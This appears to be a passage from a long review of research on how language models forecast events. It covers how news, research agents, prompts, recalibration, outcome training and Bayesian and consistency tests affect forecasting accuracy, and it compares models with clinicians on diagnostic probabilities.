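Averaged over all six subjects, the news made almost no difference, with 64% of answers correct without it and 62% with it. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly with news (66%, up from 63%), and its Brier score improved in every subject except entertainment, but the other three models all got slightly worse. All four read the same kind of excerpts on the same questions, so if the difference between them is real, it comes from how they used the news. But it could be luck, because each subject has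 only 25 questions, and one answer changes a model's accuracy in that subject by four percentage points.

Karkar and Chopra found three kinds of mistake in the models' reasoning. One is what they call recency bias, in which a model gives more weight to the latest headlines than to the longer record. For example, the models had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, a model gave a probability of 34%, reasoning that the index was near a level it had trouble passing and had few trading days left. With headlines about record highs, the model gave 54%, but the index was not above 6,050 that day.

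Rumour overweighting means treating talk of an action as if it were a decision to take it. A model without news gave a 15% chance that US tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June. After reading that such a rise was "likely", it gave 65%. Its odds rose about tenfold, from 0.18 to 1.86, so it treated the headlines as roughly ten times more probable if the rise was coming than if it wasn't. Headlines about possible tariffs are common and tariffs above 150% are rare, so the right ratio was surely much lower. Jonas made the same mistake with the dockworkers' threat.

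In the last type of error, definition drift, search results lead the model to misread a term in the question. One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, a model gave a 58% probability because they had opened in March before. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model took MATS to mean the show. It lowered its forecast to 35% because registration for the show opens months earlier. Applications to the academic programme did open in March.

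The first two mistakes are in aggregation, since the models had relevant facts but gave them too much weight. The trucking mistake is a failure of domain knowledge, because the model didn't know which facts mattered. All three examples come from questions that the models got wrong after reading the news, and a single outcome can't show that a forecast was bad. Going from 34% to 54% on a share index that was close to the target may even have been reasonable. The tariff example is the most convincing because the move was so large.

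### How far forecasts should move

Karkar and Chopra's models overreacted to some headlines, but Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) concluded in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that models change their forecasts too little. Using 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, they had each model forecast with and without the item, then checked whether its forecast moved in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's and by a similar amount.

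They used the crowd and not the outcome as their standard because a sensible update can still turn out badly.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move far too little, yet the models did poorly on direction in their tests. When they sorted each change into up, down or no change, the best model agreed with the crowd 35% of the time, about what guessing among the three would give. When they asked which way the news should push the forecast, if at all, without asking for numbers, the best model agreed 49% of the time. So part of the trouble was in producing probabilities, and Edwards thought people needed a machine for that step too.

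Giving the models every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest one, didn't help, and the two larger models agreed with the crowd less often. On the direct question about direction, the best model's agreement fell from 49% to 44%. Showing the models the crowd's forecast also brought no measurable improvement, whereas prices brought a large gain on ForecastBench.

The test put the models at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they weigh evidence. They saw one headline, while the crowd had followed everything since the question opened, so a model that changed its forecast less than the crowd did may have responded correctly to the headline. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't move from 60% to 65%, though a second method that read probabilities from inside the model gave similar results. They were small models, too, with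 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Newer and larger ones can change their forecasts a lot, as they did on the Bank of Korea question once they could search.

The study by Yuan and colleagues still offers one useful comparison, between ordinary models and versions of similar size with extra training in reasoning. Among the models with 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version agreed with the crowd's direction 35% of the time and the ordinary one 26%. Among those with 8 billion, the figures were 34% and 22%. The smallest pair hardly differed, at 25% and 24%. The models in each pair were given the same headlines and probably had similar background knowledge, so the improvement at 7 and 8 billion parameters most likely came from handling the evidence better.

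### An agent's own research

In all these experiments, someone else chose the facts. An AI agent that does its own reading might understand a subject better than one that only receives a summary. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested something close to this in October 2026. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, worked as research agents on seven recent papers on language technology. Each model read the papers and their code, searched the literature, and proposed five small experiments per paper. For each experiment, it set a threshold in advance, such as a minimum difference between two methods, and gave the probability that the result would pass it.

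Kanke then gave the same forecasting task to a fresh copy of the model. The copy received the original paper and the short plans for the five experiments, but not the code or the agent's reasoning or forecasts, and it couldn't search. Other AI systems ran the experiments, and 37% of the results passed their thresholds.

The agents had a Brier score of 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 from always giving the base rate. But they were only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 against them, so their extra reading had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

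This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that accuracy depends mostly on information. An agent's plan had to be detailed enough for another system to carry it out, and it stated the hypothesis and the closest earlier work. The plan therefore contained much of what the agent had learned, and Kanke accepts that the design may have produced part of the result. The interval also includes an advantage of 0.02, nearly half the agents' lead over the base rate. Experiments on brand new research are also hard for anyone to predict from reading, because few similar results exist yet.

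In the same study, Kanke averaged the forecasts of all six models that had seen only the paper and the plans. The average scored 0.179, better than the agents that had done the research. As with the tournament volunteers, averaging several less informed forecasts removed more error than one forecaster's extra reading did.

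## Do AI forecasters differ when given the same evidence?

Giving a model more news tests the effect of information. To test the effect of the forecaster, an experiment can keep the evidence the same and change the model, or change only how one model turns the evidence into a probability. If accuracy depends mostly on information, models given the same evidence should score about equally well.

### Four models and one set of summaries

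Liptay and colleagues tested the models on their 1,417 questions from October 2025 in two ways. In the first, each model worked as an agent, searching the frozen store of about 10,000 web pages per question. It had up to ten rounds of searching and reading, usually read 5 to 20 pages in full, and got no advice about how to forecast. In the second, the four models couldn't search and were told to forecast from the same written summaries of earlier research, much as every model in Prophet Arena gets the same articles.

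| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, shared summaries | Calibration error, own research | Calibration error, shared summaries | Resolution, own research | Resolution, shared summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
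| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

(Because of technical failures, Grok answered only 1,300 questions when it did its own research.)

Opus ranked first, 0.012 ahead of Gemini, when each model did its own research, but fell to second, 0.012 behind Gemini, when both used the shared summaries. Opus's initial lead seems to have come from its searching and reading.

The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 0.034 to 0.022 when the models had the same evidence, which suggests that differences in research accounted for about a third of it. That share depends on which models are compared, since the gap between Opus and Grok fell by about 70%, from 0.034 to 0.010.

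When GPT-5.4 and Gemini did their own research, GPT-5.4 scored worse because it had lower resolution. It also scored worse when both worked from the shared summaries, but there their resolution was almost equal, at 0.068 and 0.069, and nearly all of the difference in their scores came from calibration.

Grok was the best calibrated of the four agents but the least accurate. The summaries raised its resolution and its calibration error by 0.017 each, so its score hardly changed. Its good calibration had depended partly on making forecasts that were not very informative.

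Liptay and colleagues don't know why calibration got worse. One clue is that the models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the questions, gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the events happened. A summary about a planned event is likely to contain many announcements of it, and a model that reads them may overestimate the chance that it will happen.

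### Problems with the shared summaries

The summaries came from a different research process, in which Bosse and colleagues had an agent search the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025. GPT-5 did the research behind their best forecasts, so it apparently wrote the summaries that the four models later received. These may have left out things that Opus would have found. A summary also contains judgments about which facts matter, so the four models received some of the weighing along with the facts. For example, if GPT-5 had left the climate summit out of its notes on the Brazilian bill, the models could not have given it the right weight from those notes.

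The task changed too. An agent can look for a second source when it doubts a claim and revise its forecast over several rounds, whereas a model given a summary answers in one step. Opus's score may therefore have worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 because it lost good evidence, or because it forecasts better when it has done the reading itself. Giving Opus's notes to the other three models would help distinguish these explanations, but that requires a fuller crossed design.

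The summaries are more useful for comparing how well different models forecast from the same research. In the earlier study, three models forecast from GPT-5's research with the same prompt. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155 (lower is better). Gemini 3 Pro had better calibration and resolution than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had done the research. Liptay and colleagues later gave the same summaries and prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.009 better than Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.016).

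These differences can't come from the documents, but they could come from the models' background knowledge of Nigerian unions or European regulators. Models given the same summary differ in background knowledge, just as the specialist on Brazil and the newcomer did.

### Taking a threat for a decision

The research agents recorded every search and reasoning step, so people could examine how they went wrong. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the researchers' stronger system. They still judged most of the forecasts good, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The researchers kept only errors that the agent also made in a second run, to exclude one-off slips.

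One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new national strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October. Its president said the next stage would be "total and there will be no going back", and Opus forecast 72% and 75% in its two runs. At the same press conference, he also said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. Opus paraphrased this in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger system forecast 30%, noting that the union usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government two days before Christmas.

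Opus knew about the president's condition but gave it no weight when it combined the evidence, which was a failure of judgment. Missing the grace period was closer to a failure of knowledge. Like what Mara knew about the dockworkers, the grace period is a fact about one union, and Opus never looked for it. Its forecast of 72% was not absurd, though, since it noted that in most recent disputes a warning strike had led to an indefinite one.

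Mistaking a leader's position for a decision is harder to classify. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would carry it out within three months almost always resolved "no". This is a fact about the world, but someone who has learned it can apply it to postal contracts and European regulations alike, so in practice it works like a forecasting skill. Working out what Brazil's government wanted from the climate summit, however, needs some knowledge of Brazil.

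The reviewers also found errors that a reader could spot without knowing the subject. In some cases, the agent showed that an extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too. In others, it reasoned its way to a good forecast and then switched to a more cautious one. It also kept relying on base rates after something had disrupted the process that produced them, and recognizing such a disruption takes some knowledge of the process.

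The list comes from under 2% of the questions, and the reviewers examined only questions where forecasts had turned out badly. The questions are mostly about politics, policy and economics, so it is not surprising that misreading leaders came up so often.

### Newer models in a shared archive

The third edition of the benchmark, Bench to the Future 3, has 2,386 questions asked as of late April or May 2026. FutureSearch, the company that employs Liptay and Bosse, published results for eight models between June and August. Every agent again searched the same frozen store. On the 2,015 yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 had the best Brier score of any single model, 0.116, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.130, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 0.136 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.137. The weakest, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.147.

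The leaderboard has no shared-summary test, so these gaps again mix research with judgment. FutureSearch looked at the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Every source Opus 5 relied on had been available to all the models, and most of the wins were correct forecasts that something would not happen by its deadline. FutureSearch sees this as a sign of research skill, but it could equally be a sign of judgment, because a forecaster who knows that announced plans usually slip would win on the same questions without finding anything new. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the losing agents had read the same pages.

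The models also started with different knowledge. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, while that of GLM-5.3 and its smaller version probably ends in mid-2025. FutureSearch tested whether Opus 5 remembered outcomes and found no sign of it. Opus 5 got all five questions about events from May 2026, such as the Eurovision winner, wrong. But FutureSearch accepts that knowing the news of spring 2026 could have helped it choose better searches. The models also used different levels of reasoning effort, with Astra on its low setting and the Claude models on a very high one. The software used to run a model matters too. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, lists the same model separately for each agent program that runs it.

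### What the retrieved papers implied

For most forecasting questions, nobody can say what probability a set of documents justifies. *RAP* (Research Attention Prediction; Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where researchers can at least work out which answer the documents support. The researchers sorted 356,357 papers into fields and then into topics, and asked AI agents whether a topic's share of its field's papers had risen or fallen between two half-years. Both half-years were already over in the recognition version, but the second was still to come in the forecasting version. An agent could make up to 20 searches, each returning the titles and abstracts of up to eight papers from before the cutoff date.

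Afterwards, Wu and colleagues counted the papers each agent had retrieved and still had in view, and worked out the answer the count implied. The table shows how often that answer and the model's own answer were right on the recognition questions.

| Model | Answer implied by the retrieved papers | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.2% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 64.6% |
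| gpt-oss-120b | 66.5% | 56.2% |

The first three models retrieved evidence of almost equal quality, yet GPT-6 Sol was eight or nine percentage points more accurate than the other two. So models can differ considerably in how well they use equally good evidence, though all four would have done better by counting.

However, the counting method had an advantage because it used the researchers' topic labels for each paper, which also determined the right answer, while the agents had to work from the abstracts. The labels are also debatable. When two researchers labelled a sample of 100 papers themselves, one agreed with the labels on 78% of them and the other on 63%. The task also involved recognizing a trend that had already happened, which is not forecasting.

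In the forecasting version, the models' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Sol was right 52.7% of the time with search and 53.1% without it. On the recognition questions, search raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 72.6%.

Wu and colleagues then swapped the search histories, so that a model answered each recognition question using its searches for the matching forecasting question, and vice versa. With the swapped history, GPT-6 Sol's recognition accuracy fell from about 73% to 68%. Its forecasting searches had covered fewer and more recent papers, so it had less to compare. Its forecasting accuracy fell only from about 52% to 51%. The swap shows that evidence matters when it contains the answer, but it reveals little about forecasting, where none of the evidence seemed to help. It was also a swap between two tasks done by the same model, not between two models.

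The researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge a topic's recent trend and then forecast its next half-year. Predicting that the trend it identified would continue would have been right 43.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss. This is probably due to regression to the mean, since a topic that has just had an unusually good half-year tends to fall back in the next. Predicting the opposite would have been right about 56% of the time, more often than any of the eleven models in the study. That rule is easy to see once the results are known, and would need testing on new questions. But a forecaster could correct for regression to the mean without further evidence or any knowledge of AI research.

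### Changing the instructions

A more direct way to study aggregation is to hold the model and its evidence fixed and change only how the model reaches a probability. The easiest thing to change is the wording of the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions and giving the models no documents. In their main analysis, only two prompts differed significantly from a plain request for a forecast, and both made the forecasts worse. Prompts that asked for a base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.014, but the improvement was significant only in a simpler analysis.

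One of the two harmful prompts told the models to reason in a Bayesian way, and it worsened their scores by 0.030. It also moved their forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points compared with 13 for the plain request, although it gave them no new information. In a follow-up with 18 longer prompts, only one had a significant effect, and it was also harmful. Superforecasters had written that prompt, which took the model through a series of odds.

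These models had little evidence beyond what they remembered from training, and their Brier scores of 0.208 to 0.227 were not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Prompting did help a newer model that was given documents. On the shared summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 with a simple prompt and 0.129 with a longer one that included forecasting tips, according to Liptay and colleagues (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.006 to 0.018). The model and the evidence were the same, so the whole improvement came from the aggregation step. It was as large as Opus's lead over Gemini when they did their own research. Opus scored 0.131 as a research agent with either prompt.

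### Keeping notes and multiplying odds

Another approach, tested in Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), has the model write down a probability after each search, along with the evidence for and against and the questions still open. On 400 ForecastBench questions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier Index from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4's fell by 0.4, which could be due to chance.

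Most of the gain was on market questions, for which the prompt included the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these without the notes and 84.2 with them, while copying the price would have scored 81.5. Keeping notes also reduced the standard deviation between repeated runs on market questions from 9 percentage points to 3. So the notes may have worked mainly by reducing noise, as training did for the tournament volunteers. But the list of open questions in the notes also guided the next search, which could have improved the research as well.

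Kevin Murphy also tested Edwards's old idea of leaving the arithmetic to a computer. Gemini 3 Flash read the results of each search and rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and then if it were not. Software added 0.5 to each rating, divided the first by the second to get a likelihood ratio, and multiplied the ratios from all the searches. Ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5 / 3.5, or about 2.4.

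On 80 questions, with the same evidence in the same order, the formula did much worse than letting the model update its own probability. The Brier Index was 70.4 for the model's own updates, 65.7 for the best version of the formula, and 63.1 for ignoring the evidence. The formula reached 65.7 only when the software raised each ratio to the power 0.35, which turns 2.4 into about 1.4. That suggests the search results overlapped heavily, like the nine weather charts. Murphy chose the power on the same 80 questions, which should have raised the formula's score. Some of the gap may come from poor ratings, since Flash was the smaller of the two Gemini models in the study.

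Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, got better results from a similar idea. Their agent first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, such as a standard formula for how far a share price may move, and uses it to calculate a starting probability. It then lists developments that the model doesn't cover, merges or drops any that share a cause, and gives each remaining one a multiplier, which software applies to the odds. A multiplier of 1.5 moves a forecast from 50% to 60%, but from 5% to only about 7%.

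With GPT-5.4, this procedure improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, compared with an ordinary search agent. But it also changed what the agent researched, because the agent looked for the numbers its formula needed. To test the combining step alone, Cao and colleagues compared two methods on 37 events. Multiplying the odds scored 0.076, while letting the model combine the same kind of evidence in prose scored 0.082. With so few events, a difference this small could easily be luck.

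Most of the accuracy seems to have come from the formula. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would pass a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098, and the later adjustments improved that only to 0.094. Cao and colleagues may have succeeded where Murphy's multiplication failed because many of their questions had a good starting point and the agent removed overlapping evidence before the software multiplied anything.

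The agent wrote down every multiplier, so Cao and colleagues could have an AI judge check them against later events. On share prices, 73% of the multipliers pointed the right way. Those of the wrong size were more often too large than too small. The agent also neglected facts it had found. News of a ceasefire with Iran was driving a broad rise in share prices, and the agent's search notes often mentioned the ceasefire, but it listed this as a factor in only about half of the affected forecasts. As with the climate summit in Opus's second run, the agent had the fact but didn't use it fully.

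### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Statistical recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its finished probabilities. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that language models hedge towards 50%, for instance by saying 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They correct this with a method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and outcomes:

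new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a

If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With a = 2 and b = 0, a 60% forecast has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25, or 69%. Changing b moves all forecasts towards "yes" or "no". Alur and colleagues say that simple corrections that push forecasts away from 50% are often enough for large gains. But Kevin Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only small gains for Kimi K2.5.

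These results are compatible, because recalibration can remove only calibration error, and some models have little of it. When Opus 4.6 did its own research, perfect recalibration would have improved its score only from 0.131 to about 0.126. With the shared summaries, it would have improved GPT-5.4's score from 0.156 to about 0.130, the same as Gemini's after recalibration. These recalibrated scores are optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same questions used for scoring. The right correction also depends on the type of calibration error. Models that give 40% on average when 29% of events happen need a shift towards "no", and pushing their forecasts away from 50% might not help.

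The strongest system that Liptay and colleagues built seems to owe part of its success to better calibration. On 1,367 of the questions it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus and 0.125 for a plain average of four agents' forecasts. Both the system and the plain average had a resolution of 0.081, but the system's calibration error was 0.002, compared with 0.007 for the average. The system pools several runs, uses forecasts on related questions and corrects for past miscalibration. The researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted it too closely to these questions.

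### Training on outcomes

Recalibration adjusts a model's answers after it gives them, whereas training can change how it reaches them. Most training on real outcomes has started from evidence that other software had already collected. Turtel and colleagues did this, and so did the forecasting company Mantic in 2026, according to *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast, using GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates, and the training rewarded each forecast according to its Brier score.

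They also gave a definition of the two abilities that could, in principle, be measured. Let q be the best forecast that anyone could make from the whole archive, h the best that anyone could make from the documents the agent read, and p the agent's own forecast. Then, averaged over many questions:

average of (q − p)² = average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term on the right is the loss from incomplete research, and the second is the loss from turning the documents into the wrong probability. They add up because h is the average of q across all the cases in which the agent would have read the same documents, so the errors in h are uncorrelated with anything the agent does with those documents. This settles the dispute about likelihood ratios by definition. Jonas's ignorance of how often the dockworkers bluff counts as bad aggregation, because h is the probability that a reader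 who knew what the documents imply would give.

Nobody knows q or h for real questions, so Ye and colleagues measured the two abilities another way. They took the articles that the model had found before training and those it found after, and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. Some questions have more than two possible answers, and the scores below add up the squared gaps for every answer, so they can't be compared with scores on the other benchmarks.

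| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Having articles improved every model's score by at least 0.099, more than any change of forecaster did. Articles the model found after training improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016 more than those it found before. Given the same articles, the model scored about 0.06 better after training. Roughly four-fifths of the model's improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and one-fifth from finding better evidence. Both sets of articles came from versions of the same model, so the table doesn't show how much a far better researcher would add.

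More than half of the improvement with articles also appeared without them. On the questions alone, the model scored 0.801 before training, worse than the 0.771 from giving every answer the same probability. After training it scored 0.765. Much of what it learned was apparently to avoid reckless probabilities, although it may also have learned some facts about recent events. The remaining gain of about 0.025 is the best estimate of how much better it became at weighing what it read.

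Calibration can easily change on its own, as a detail of the training method shows. The method rewards a model's attempts at a question when they score above the average for the group of attempts. A common extra step divides the rewards by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and all the attempts are close to it. Their scores will be about four times as spread out if the event doesn't happen as if it does, because the Brier penalty near 80% is much steeper when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread then gives a "no" only a quarter of its proper influence relative to a "yes", so training pulls the forecast towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), which is 94%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained with this step had worse Brier scores than those trained without it, but picked the most likely answer about as often.

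Training only the final step may also weaken the rest of the process, because a model that is always given its evidence isn't rewarded for looking for more. Ye and colleagues used the same GLM model to test OpenForecaster, a method that trains a model on documents retrieved in advance. When the trained model could search for itself, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its score got worse on one of their two benchmarks, from 0.731 to 0.765, and improved on the other, from 0.612 to 0.583.

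## How to test the aggregation step on its own

A score on real questions reflects both research and judgment. To test the aggregation step separately, researchers have to hold the facts constant, know what probability the facts justify, or both. Every method they have tried leaves something out.

| Test | What researchers know or control | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer task | The evidence and the correct probability | Judging what real evidence implies |
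| Consistency check | The rules that any set of probabilities must obey | Whether the probabilities match the world |
| Ability test | Scores on short puzzles | How people handle evidence in actual forecasts |
| Simulated world | The true probability of each event | Some of the evidence behind that probability |
| Crossed design | Who found the evidence and who judged it | What each judge already knew |

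### Tasks with a known right answer

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the poker chip experiments for language models. In one task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin that may be biased, and after each flip it gives the probability that the next one will be heads. A forecaster who starts with no idea how biased the coin is should answer (h + 1) / (t + 2) after t flips with h heads. After 15 heads in 20 flips, that is 16/22, or 73%.

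The researchers tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, as Edwards's students did, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave different forecasts when they saw the same flips in one message instead of one at a time, so some of the error came from the format.

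In another task, the models read one user's ratings of 50 films and had to identify which of four types the user was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues hid the titles so that knowing about films wouldn't help. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably lead to better predictions.

All seven models were from older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also tested models that reason at length and run code. In their test, ProteinWorld, another language model makes up names for protein classes, properties and experiments, and random probabilities link them. The model under test is given a starting probability for each class, picks an experiment, sees the result and updates its probabilities.

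Researchers can compare the model with two programs. The first calculates the exact probabilities justified by the results the model obtained, so any difference from the model's answer comes from aggregation. The second chooses its own experiments, so its lead over the model also includes the effect of the model choosing less useful evidence. Ye and colleagues defined a similar split for real forecasts but couldn't calculate it directly.

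Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities, even over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities on problems that have no exact formula. Qiu and colleagues, among others, had fine-tuned models to make Bayesian updates because they assumed models couldn't do this well unaided.

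The best models can now do the arithmetic that Edwards wanted to give to a computer. This doesn't show that they do it when they read the news, where nobody supplies the likelihoods. Jonas would pass any test that supplies them, because he did the arithmetic correctly even though he misjudged how often the dockworkers bluff.

### Medical cases

Medical diagnosis is a useful middle ground between coin-flip problems and news forecasting. The cases are realistic, but researchers have published how common the diseases are and how accurate the tests are, so a doctor's probability can be checked against the one calculated from those figures.

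*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care. For each of four patients, the practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A fifth question concerned a made-up test and gave all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) put the same five cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 times each. The table gives the median answers.

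| Case | Published evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before a chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before a mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Heart disease, before a stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Heart disease, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
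| Urinary infection, before a urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Made-up test, after a positive result | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The made-up test is for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. It detects everyone who is ill and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the chance that someone with a positive result is ill is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%. They had every number they needed, so the error was in aggregation.

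In the four realistic cases, Morgan and colleagues could separate errors in the clinicians' starting probabilities from errors in how much they updated. They worked out the likelihood ratio implied by each clinician's change in odds. For a positive X-ray, the median was 4.8, compared with 2.6 in the published evidence. The clinicians' starting probabilities were too high, and they raised them too much after a positive X-ray.

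Starting with too high a probability mattered more than using too high a likelihood ratio. A clinician who starts at 33%, near the middle of the published range, and uses the correct ratio reaches 56%. Starting at 33% but using a ratio of 4.8 gives 70%, while starting at 80% and using the correct ratio gives 91%. For the urine culture, the clinicians' median ratio was 9, which matched the evidence, and nearly all the error came from the starting probability. Some clinicians recognized that the patient had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection.

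Not knowing how common a disease is looks like a gap in knowledge. Misjudging how much a test result changes the odds is harder to classify, because a clinician may not know how accurate the test is, or may know and fail to use it. The median clinician treated a positive stress test as if it multiplied the odds by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. Also asking the clinicians how often sick and healthy people test positive would have helped separate these explanations, much as Phillips asked his editors about single letter pairs.

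GPT-4 got the made-up test right almost every time, so it could do the arithmetic when the question supplied the numbers. But its median estimate for heart disease rose from 3% to 69% after a positive stress test, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 70. A test of arithmetic alone would have missed this error. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) reports that OpenAI's later o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 on the five cases, except on the stress test, where it came closer to the evidence.

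More than half of the clinicians were still in training, but experienced doctors made similar mistakes. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same pattern among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios. The cases are less useful for testing AI models now than in 2023, because the questions and answers have been in print for years and newer models may have trained on them.

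### Consistency checks

Forecasts of related events must obey the rules of probability. The chance that a candidate wins by at least five points can't be higher than the chance that she wins by at least one. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, as must those of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Researchers can check these rules as soon as a forecaster answers, without waiting for outcomes or worrying about leaked ones. Paleka and colleagues applied such checks to language models in 2025.

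Breaking the rules of probability can cost money. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, someone gives one side a 60% chance of winning and the other 50%, when exactly one must win. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for two tickets that each pay $1 if their side wins. She pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1, which could search the news, gave probabilities that were far from adding up to 100%. The squared error was 0.047 for an event and its opposite, and 0.224 for longer lists of outcomes. If these are average squared gaps, the totals typically missed 100% by around 22 and 47 points respectively. The larger gap is in the same range as the one for Tetlock's experts and their scenarios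 for Canada.

Some of this could be noise, because the system answers each question separately. If two independent answers varied as much as Opus 4.6's did on hard questions, their sum would differ from 100% by about 11 points, even if the model had no systematic tendency to contradict itself.

A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. Jonas's 69% chance of a strike is consistent with a 31% chance of no strike, whatever Mara knows about the union. Someone who gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite passes the same check without knowing anything about the events. The rules limit how probabilities relate to each other but do almost nothing to determine which ones are accurate.

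Yuan, Alur and colleagues compared several ways of removing the contradictions on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The table shows how each changed the Brier score and the violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
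| Move to a nearby consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

(Negative numbers are improvements in both columns.)

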